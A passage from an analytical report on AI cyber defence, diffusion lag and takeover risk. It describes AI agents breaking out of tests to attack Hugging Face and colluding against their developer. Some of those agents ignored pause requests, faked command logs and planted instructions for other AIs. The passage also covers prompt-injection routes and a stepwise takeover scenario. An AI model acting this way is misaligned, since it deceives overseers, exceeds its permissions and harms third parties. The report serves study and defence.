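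The likely reason is that the defender knew exactly what to repair. The attacker also waited while the defender made the repairs. The experiment therefore supports Buterin's hope about software that developers test before release more than it supports AI defence during a live attack. It covered only one program, so the 90% figure may not apply to others.

### What the tests leave out

None of the experiments resembles a long campaign. The matches lasted 15 minutes, the attacks on the smaller networks an hour, and the longest defended run about 12 hours. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* began to lose track of passwords and repeat work because its history no longer fitted into its memory. Newer models may well handle long sessions better. An attacker could also stay quiet for months, but nobody has tested this.

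Defenders would have to last just as long. A defensive AI with a hypothetical 1% chance each day of disabling itself by mistake, as alias2-mini did, would get through six months without doing so only about 16% of the time, and a six-hour test would almost never reveal the problem.

The tests also provide little evidence about an attacker that is far ahead of its defender. Apart from the runs with alias2-mini, both sides used the same model. The strongest attackers in AISI's tests, the Astra models, faced no active defender, and the attackers that did face one were considerably weaker. The results therefore can't be combined to estimate how Astra would do against a good defender. They also can't show what happens if people must rely on open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

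Real organisations would give a defensive AI less freedom than it had in the experiments, where it could change every password in the company without asking anybody. A manager might have to approve that first, for the reasons that Chismon gives. The tests leave out the problem of trust that Byrnes emphasises, because the researchers decided to trust the defender. They could include it by making the AI wait for a human decision and measuring how much the delay weakens the defence.

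The attackers had to follow rules as well. During development, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that blocked attackers targeted the platform hosting the simulation and the defender's own computer. One attacker read the defender's instructions, including its passwords, on a machine the two AIs shared. The researchers separated the machines and told later attackers which systems were out of bounds. But a misaligned AI wouldn't respect those limits, and in a real company it might well run on the same computers as the defence.

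All of these tests took place inside computers, and none tested takeover. There are no comparable results for engineered disease or armed force, though some parts of a defence could be tested safely. For example, researchers could have an AI argue for a harmless false claim to volunteers, and give half of them their own AI adviser. Varying the adviser's ability would show how much weaker than the persuader it could be and still help.

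### A curve instead of a score

A single success rate doesn't show how much the result depends on the defender's capability. Testers could measure this by keeping the attacker and the network the same, varying the defender, and plotting attack success against defender capability. Repeating the test with a stronger attacker would show how much the defender has to improve to hold attack success at the same rate.

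In a hypothetical test, two attackers with capabilities of 60 and 70 on some agreed scale attack the same network many times. All the defenders have the same budget, passwords and head start. The testers count a defence that interrupts essential services as a success for the attacker.

| Defender's capability | Success rate of the attacker at 60 | Success rate of the attacker at 70 |
|---|---|---|
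| No AI defender | 95% | 100% |
| 20 | 80% | 95% |
| 40 | 50% | 85% |
| 60 | 20% | 70% |
| 80 | 5% | 50% |

The weaker attacker succeeds half the time against a defender at 40, and the stronger one against a defender at 80. Taking even odds as the threshold, its slope is:

(70 − 60)/(80 − 40) = 0.25

Each extra point of defence thus raises the threshold by a quarter of a point. This slope of 1/4 is close to the 1/5 in the shallower of the two earlier rules, θ(*D*) = 46 + *D*/5. If the stronger attacker's success rate had already fallen to 50% against a defender at 50, the slope would have been 1, as in the rule θ(*D*) = *D* + 30. The slope for break-ins may differ from the slope for takeover, but measuring it would at least replace a guess about one part of the problem.

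Even odds are a lenient standard when failure would be catastrophic. If the limit were 5%, a defender at 80 would barely meet it against the weaker attacker, and no defender in the table would meet it against the stronger one. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own standard.

The hardest part might be measuring how capable the defenders are. General test scores and hacking scores would not be enough, since alias2-mini sometimes defended well despite being useless as an attacker. Scores on a separate set of defensive tasks, such as repairing a flaw without breaking the program, would probably predict a defender's performance better. Testers would also need a separate curve for each of several networks, because the company and military networks differed so much.

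Useful curves need many more runs than the experiments so far have used. If an attacker succeeds in five of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to about 40–60%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 100 runs for each of the ten combinations in the table would cost about $168,000 for the attacker alone. Defended runs might take longer, and the defenders' AI would cost extra, but a government or a large AI company could afford the total.

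The April experiment provides a rough start on such a table. At the technology company, the attacker took 11 machines with no defender, 11 against alias2-mini and 6 against Opus 4.6, so only Opus 4.6, the stronger defender, reduced the number. AISI's results for Zero Energy would fill only the first row, which has no defender. The institute said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, which would let it start filling in the other rows.

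## How fast defensive AI reaches governments, infrastructure and poorer states

In the experiments with an AI defender, the researchers had already installed it and let it act freely. A hospital or a water company would have to do both itself, and the defender would add nothing to *D* until then. The *diffusion lag* is the time between when a defensive capability first exists and when it is in use where people need it. The lag can be long even when the defence works well and costs little.

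The same lag leaves defenders further behind when AI improves faster. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports AISI's finding that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. By the earlier formula, 2^(*L*/*T*), an organisation that relies on year-old AI is behind the leading models by a factor of 8 at the new pace and about 2.8 at the old one. A misaligned AI could therefore be far ahead of most of its targets even if it had no lead over the best trusted system. This calculation overstates the disadvantage for some defences, since a flaw repaired last year stays repaired however capable the attacker becomes.

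### Five steps before a defence counts

The table divides the lag into steps. The months are invented, for a large software company and a regional water company.

| Step | What has to happen | Software company | Water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A developer lets the organisation use a capable model | 0 | 3 |
| Purchase | Managers find money for the model and for staff | 1 | 6 |
| Integration | Engineers connect it to the organisation's own systems | 2 | 6 |
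| Permission to act | Somebody decides what it may change without asking | 1 | 3 |
| Repair | Staff fix or replace whatever turns out to be unsafe | 2 | 18 |
| Total | | 6 | 36 |

If better AI made integration three times as fast, the water company would save only 4 of its 36 months. Some steps can overlap, so the real total might be lower, but replacing old control equipment would still take 18 months.

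Developers sometimes restrict access to their models because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for a criminal. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine later reported that Anthropic was extending access to 150 more organisations. Together, these are a tiny share of the organisations an attacker could target, though some partners, such as Microsoft, write software that a great many others use.

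Running a model may cost a defender less than the skilled staff needed to check its findings. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers spent two weeks and less than £1,000 on models that searched a copy of the institute's own research platform for weaknesses. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. Having a model simply read the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because the model exaggerated so many problems that the most experienced of the engineers had to sort through the results. A small utility can afford the £1,000 but may not employ anyone who can sort the results.

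Getting permission takes time mostly because a mistaken action can break a live system, as Chismon argued. How long integration and repair take depends more on the organisation, and some organisations are very bad at both.

### Organisations with little money and old systems

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many defenders don't invest more as the danger grows, although much of the writing on attack and defence assumes they do. These "trailing-edge organizations", as the paper calls them, rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install security updates late. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

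Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. An attack needed skilled people at many stages, and there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies, so most companies escaped notice. AI makes the gamble worse by making each extra attack cheaper and by shortening the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. One of the two researchers turned several serious flaws into working attacks within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the programs' change histories. Every published fix therefore gives attackers a hint about how to break into systems that haven't installed it.

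The main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had money and a security department. In March 2017 the makers of an open-source component announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff installed the fix within days but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through that application in May and went unnoticed until late July, by which time they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of equipment.

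Murphy and Stone suggest that an AI that kept such an inventory could have found the forgotten server. They are probably right, but ordinary software could have kept one too, and Equifax hadn't acted on the audit. The case is therefore only weak evidence that better tools would have helped, and stronger evidence that a company can leave a known weakness in place for years.

Defensive AI tools spread more easily when they need little adaptation to each organisation. An AI that reviews code works in much the same way everywhere, because the number of programming languages is limited. Tools that watch a network for intruders have to learn each organisation's own mix of equipment, and someone has to pay for that every time. Organisations that are slow to adopt defensive AI still benefit when their suppliers use AI to write safer products, but only once they install the new versions.

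Old equipment can delay even a simple repair. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, was easy to fix in web servers. But makers of industrial control systems had built those servers into their products, which they had to rebuild and test before their customers were safe. This took weeks, and it never happened where the maker had gone out of business. Even a power company with an excellent defensive AI would have had to wait, unless it could isolate or replace the equipment.

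Public services have already suffered from such delays. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch, and badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol in the American South, which the alleged attackers said they had not intended. Both incidents show that criminals of fairly ordinary skill can disrupt essential services when the operators are badly prepared, though neither came close to a takeover.

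The economic part of the argument needs some adjustment for a misaligned AI, which wouldn't choose its targets for profit. It might ignore a small firm that a criminal would extort. It might also break into a firm that no criminal would bother with, to use a server where it was unlikely to be noticed, so being an unprofitable target would offer that firm little protection.

### Countries that can lose access

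On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

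Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use this episode to extend Murphy and Stone's argument from organisations to countries. A country whose defenders can't get leading models, because of price, missing infrastructure or another state's export rules, is in effect on the trailing edge. Its attackers may not have the same problem, because they can abuse ordinary commercial accounts or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

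The interruption lasted less than three weeks, which is short compared with the patching delay at Equifax. But it made *D* less reliable, because a foreign government could now lower it with a letter. The loss would be greatest for a defence that needs a model running all the time, such as an AI that watches for intruders. Repairs made with the model's help would stay in place, so a country that fears being cut off has a reason to use its access for lasting repairs while it can.

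Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping an open-weight model in reserve, having at least two independent suppliers and regularly practising switching between them. Using an open-weight model requires hardware as well as the weights. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running that model on 64 or more specialised processors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure to run such models for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for skilled people and testing. Training a leading model would cost far more, and they consider it out of reach for all but a handful of states.

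They describe a national capability that trails the frontier as "a floor, not parity". It would be good enough for much routine work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are urgent. This fits the experiments in which alias2-mini, useless as an attacker, defended some networks as well as a much stronger model did. A trailing capability would be less useful against an attack nobody had seen before.

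Some poorer countries are acquiring computing power. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus, with foreign partners and hardware. India supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages and used in health and education, and in 2026 it gained a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips. These projects are weak evidence of whether a Kenyan power company or an Indian hospital uses AI to protect itself, which is what matters for *D*. Cyberattacks can become national emergencies, as when Costa Rica declared one in 2022 after a ransomware campaign against its government.

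Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that export controls on software tend to fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls can take time to fail, and that going months without the best models would do real harm while capabilities are growing quickly. This reply is fair but weaker for countries that couldn't have afforded those models anyway. Those countries can probably make more use of the advice that money buys more protection when spent on basic security than on training models.

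That advice was based partly on the observation that AI had not yet broken into systems with sound basic security. The Astra models' success against Zero Energy makes that observation harder to rely on, although nobody was guarding that network. Basic security is still worth having, but it may no longer be enough for an organisation that a capable AI specifically targets.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

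Large software companies are fixing security flaws much faster than before. Microsoft issued more than 1,400 security fixes in October 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Its previous record for a whole year was 1,261, set in 2020. It fixed another 1,093 flaws in November, bringing the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it averaged about 100 fixes a month. Microsoft credits AI with the increase in flaws found. Anthropic reports a similar change at Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose latest release had over five times as many patches as usual.

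These figures don't cover the time customers take to install the patches. Security experts told Krebs that such large batches put extra strain on the corporate security teams that have to install them. In October, Infosecurity Magazine cited an estimate from the ratings company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If capabilities double every four months, leading models would become about 1.7 times as capable in that time.

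Repair has gone much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers or small teams often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in this software. By 2 November, the ledger listed 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that maintainers had not yet fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By these counts, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

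The counts come from the security company VulnCheck, and the true share is probably higher. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. The dashboard counts any published repair, whether or not the maintainer answered Anthropic. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

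Which count is used matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the small rise in fixes since September as a failure. The September figures below are from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Count | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
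| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 | +2,770 |

According to the dashboard, maintainers were still fixing about a hundred flaws a month, but unanswered reports accumulated many times faster. Many of those reports were less than two months old, so some of the delay may disappear as maintainers catch up.

Some of the reported flaws also don't need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Across projects, among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude judged 91.5% to be high or critical severity, while maintainers judged 51.3% to be. A low repair rate is therefore partly due to poor reports, but someone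 still has to read every report to identify the poor ones.

Checking has become the bottleneck for Anthropic too. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. It now offers projects free scans and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all findings. This gets the information out faster but leaves the sorting to maintainers, who have less time for it.

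Anthropic did much better with its own systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The numbers aren't directly comparable, because an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability. Still, Anthropic owns those systems, employs the engineers who maintain them and can order repairs, while a volunteer project may have none of these advantages.

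In 2025 Murphy and Stone thought that most systems did not remain insecure for lack of patches. They noted that software makers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero within its deadline, normally 90 days. The ledger suggests that this no longer holds for some open-source projects, because AI has greatly increased the number of reports but not the number of maintainers.

The strongest counter-evidence is that attackers use very few of the flaws. They had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Martin wrote in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The NCSC did see more AI-driven attacks that autumn, though they used already known weaknesses. If most flaws are harmless in practice, a large backlog matters less than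 it seems.

But even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, the number they exploit can grow as the total grows. At 1%, for example, they would use 500 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,000 out of 100,000. The share also reflects the needs of human attackers, who can usually get in with a stolen password or an old flaw and have little reason to try the rest. A misaligned AI facing a target with good passwords might need the flaws that human attackers ignore. The low rate of exploitation suggests that the backlog hasn't yet caused a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about how the backlog would affect a takeover attempt.

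### What governments have started

The British government has tried to get defensive AI into its own departments faster. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in 2026 in which staff from nine public organisations used leading models to search government code. They spent £13,000 on the models and made 407 findings. One critical flaw would have let an outsider run commands on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

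This is the best evidence that public bodies can move quickly from getting access to defensive AI to making repairs. But several steps in the trial were unusually short. The code was already public, so departments could share it with AI companies after little extra review. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped, and people made every important decision. The organisers warn that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". They plan a second phase with more departments and non-public code, which should give a better idea of the usual lag.

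Cyber Shield is a much larger plan, in which the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology want AI agents to find and repair weaknesses, sometimes without human intervention. The agents would work first in government and critical services, and later through commercial products. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reports that the plan is intended to cover old systems too. The agents would share what they learned across organisations, and could work at national level or under the authority of the organisation they protect.

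Security specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that it would arrive quickly. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio pointed to old infrastructure, patching schedules and a cost that public bodies and critical operators might struggle to sustain. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the findings of a national scanner. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that his testers commonly find weak passwords, poor monitoring and wrong settings, many of which an AI agent wouldn't flag. Their doubts are mostly about integration and repair, which a central programme can't do for thousands of organisations. The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges", and Martin reports Chismon's warning that organisations can't simply wait for AI to protect them.

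*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that AI won't strengthen American defenders unless governments and companies deliberately deploy it widely. Murphy and Stone make more specific proposals, none of which requires a better model. They want governments to pay for security audits at small organisations and to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. They also want each organisation to give one executive the authority to order security changes, and to measure how long it takes to install a security fix on all its systems.

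### When the weakest adopters set the threshold

Whether slow adopters make a takeover easier depends on how many targets the attacker needs and whether it can choose them. Suppose a country has ten power companies, and seizing control of them requires capability levels of 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 85. The government can afford to raise the three weakest to 70.

| What the attacker needs | Threshold before the help | Threshold after the help |
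|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 40 | 55 |
| Any five companies | 60 | 70 |
| All ten companies | 85 | 85 |

If an attacker needs only one of the ten companies, the capability threshold for takeover depends on the slowest adopter, and helping any other company first is wasted effort. If the attacker needs all ten, the threshold depends on the best-defended company, and the slower adopters hardly matter. In either case, improving the average company's defenses could leave the threshold unchanged.

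A takeover would probably need both kinds of target at different stages. In Karnofsky's account, the AIs first gather money and servers, and only later overpower everyone else. They could take these resources from whichever companies or countries were easiest to rob. Later they would face the armed forces of the strongest states, and perhaps the largest data centres, and would have little choice of target.

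A route to takeover is as hard as its hardest step, so weak adopters often won't determine the outcome. If a route involves robbing a careless company, which requires a capability of 40, and defeating an army, which requires 80, then raising the company's figure to 60 still leaves the route's threshold at 80. Better security at the company would prevent a good deal of harm and might expose the AI early, but it wouldn't stop an AI capable of defeating the army.

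A slow adopter could lower the capability an AI would need to take over, even from countries with excellent defences, if its weakness let the AI avoid the hardest step. A small supplier might have access to a ministry's network, or its software might run inside a weapon system. Murphy and Stone warn that a well-defended company can inherit its suppliers' flaws in this way. An AI might also build weapons in a country that couldn't detect the work.

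Poorer states may be less useful to an attacker than their weak defences suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI. A country without the 64 processors needed to run a defensive model can't secretly host millions of copies of a misaligned one. It could still shelter a few copies, or a laboratory. But if an AI needed enormous computing power, the important targets would be data centres in rich countries, and many of those data centres belong to companies that adopt defences early.

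Data on repair times would help settle the matter if operators published figures for the slowest tenth of repairs as well as the median, broken down by service (water, power and health) and by country income level. A median of two weeks is compatible with one hospital in ten taking a year. Investigators could also record where each serious intrusion began. If most attacks on well-defended organisations started at a weak supplier, the laggards would matter far more than the power-company example implies.

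An exercise could test this. Testers would build a copy of a well-defended ministry and several of its suppliers, then have the same AI attack it many times. In half the runs the AI could attack only the ministry, and in the other half it could go through the suppliers. If it succeeded much more often in the second half, slow adopters would be setting the threshold for that target. The testers could then secure one supplier at a time and see how many they had to secure before the difference disappeared.

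## AI deployed everywhere as a target

Suppliers that adopt defensive AI late can weaken a well-defended ministry, but adopting it early also creates risks. To find intruders and repair flaws, an AI needs access to much of the network, and an attacker who takes control of it gets the same access. A misaligned AI doing this work wouldn't need to break in. Installing AI can therefore shrink a network's attack surface (all the points where someone can attack it) by removing old flaws, while also adding new points of attack.

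### Four ways in

In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one of its fictional examples, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save trouble, gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The intruder can do this much only because of the agent's credentials and permissions, and would gain little from an agent that could only draft orders.

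Attackers can sometimes redirect an AI agent by writing to it. Language models don't reliably separate their instructions from the material they read, so hostile text in an email or on a web page can change what they do. Defensive AI is especially exposed because its work includes reading what attackers send. An attacker who can use the same model can also test messages on it in private until one works, which isn't possible with a human guard.

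Such rehearsal is most valuable when many institutions rely on the same few models, because they then share any fault in those models. In the earlier example of ten power companies, an attacker that needed all ten faced a threshold of 85, the level of the best-defended one. Suppose all ten gave wide permissions to one model, and an attacker at 60 could redirect it. The threshold would fall to 60, and the best-defended company's own network security would no longer help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a similar danger from faults planted on purpose. A whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems and inherit their secret loyalty.

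The defending AI may also be misaligned, and it could cause trouble without wanting power. The agencies' guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's running time and disables security updates because they require restarts. It also warns that an agent might conceal flaws it has found. A misaligned defender that knew of unrepaired flaws and kept them secret would be well placed for the kind of late strike that Barten and Martin describe, after companies have come to depend on it.

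### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another, on a set of hacking exercises. Some exercises were impossible as set. An agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave messages in a shared software store, and other agents soon replied. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

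They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so they could have submitted the answers without the attack.

Most of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until 19 July. By then, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate run had used keys left behind by the first group to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster.

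The agents divided up the work much as people would. One with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This matters for arguments like Karnofsky's, which depend on large numbers of AIs cooperating. These agents cooperated against their developer's intentions, although OpenAI had trained its agents to work together on some other tasks and suspects the habit spread from there.

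The agents also interfered with each other. Some ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Another agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped them when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, even though that message carried no authority. A defensive AI that gave way so easily would be easy to manipulate with hostile text.

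About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Both models came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from this incident whether agents from unrelated developers might have agreed less readily.

### How far it was from a takeover

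These agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in their reported motives suggests that they wanted lasting control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the same inquiry, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The inquiry didn't examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

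OpenAI had also left out protections that it includes in its public products. In later tests, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hindsight may explain part of this result. Still, the incident is much better evidence about capable, unmonitored agents than about the same agents under supervision.

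Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a darker view. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. The route she has in mind starts inside an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable whatever might detect it.
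2. They draw newer and more capable models into it.
3. The company hands over more of its work to these models, until the hidden group controls how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same models, which puts physical power within reach.

In August Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. One reader doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open that soon, and another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task. The second reader is probably right about these agents, but this is only partly reassuring because, as Cotra argues, they could have directed the same efforts at human investigators instead of an automated scorer. Her 50% figure is an impression, and the later steps need years of misplaced trust or very fast progress. The first step is the more immediate concern because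 it doesn't require an army or a factory.

The investigators also had to rely on AI analysis they couldn't fully check, a problem that any defender who relies on AI will face. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They never caught it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. Three experts with about $400,000 of free computing credit could check only part of its work, and a water company would check much less.

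### Other tests that reached real systems

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. By then, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

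AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident at AISI in late July in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. An agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, so hostile text can come from an AI as well as from a criminal.

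AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It doesn't yet know how far they understood that their targets were real. But AISI writes that several attempts failed because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### Permissions, logs and emergency shutdown

On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's fuller summary, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, begins with how much autonomy an agent needs. Many agents only have to make suggestions. The table matches the NCSC's main measures to the four mechanisms. It also includes the use of several suppliers, which comes from Forethought's recommendation that governments buy AI for critical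 systems from independent providers.

| Mechanism | Main measures | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold credentials and permissions | A separate identity for each agent, the fewest permissions that will do, and credentials that soon expire | An AI that repairs systems has to be able to change them |
| Hostile text redirects agents | Blocked connections by default, and human approval for risky actions | A defender has to read material that attackers write |
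| Institutions share a few models | Several suppliers | Similar training may produce similar faults |
| The defending AI is misaligned | Live monitoring, logs that nobody can alter, and immediate shutdown | Somebody has to notice in time |

The Hugging Face incident supports the advice about logs. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed better ones.

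Shutdown is the simplest measure, and the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". In both July incidents, noticing the problem took much longer than stopping it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the first message on the new board and the alarm. Stopping agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind, as the abandoned keys showed.

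Switching off a defensive AI also switches off the defence it provides. An attacker might try to make a loyal AI look faulty so that its owners shut it down. An operator therefore needs a second defence that works without the first, which is another reason to have more than one supplier. Hugging Face needed such an alternative when it was attacked. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, it couldn't use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* identifies the replacement as the open-weight GLM-5.2.

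### Whether organisations follow the advice

The evidence on this comes from cases and official impressions, not surveys. The six agencies write that organisations "often grant permissions too broadly" when they design agents, but give no figures. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, yet report in the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Even the NCSC, one of the six, is helping to build Cyber Shield, which may prove justified but goes well beyond low-risk tasks.

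The two July incidents are discouraging because both organisations had unusual expertise. OpenAI already monitored much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. In early July, a security team rebuilt the shared software store, which happened to erase the messages, without realising what they meant. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

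Both have since tightened their rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Ordinary companies have less expertise and haven't had such a public embarrassment, so they probably lag further behind. Regulators could check this by asking operators to list what each agent is allowed to do and what it has done in the past month, and by timing an unannounced shutdown.

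### An AI that repairs most flaws

One of the agencies' examples is an AI that installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. Someone without special privileges asks it to install an update and clear the firewall's logs, and it does both. Suppose a water company installs such an AI, which repairs most of the known flaws. The invented figures below represent the capabilities needed to seize control of the company's pumps.

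| Arrangement | Outsider using a software flaw | Outsider redirecting the AI | The AI acting by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | – | – |
| AI with wide permissions | 70 | 55 | 20 |
| AI proposes repairs and staff install them | 50 | 75 | 50 |

When the AI has wide permissions, the threshold for outsiders rises from 40 to 55, the capability needed to redirect the AI, which is now their easiest route. The company is safer against outsiders as long as redirecting the AI is harder than exploiting the old flaws was. If an attacker at 35 could redirect it, the company would be less safe against outsiders than before, however many flaws the AI had repaired.

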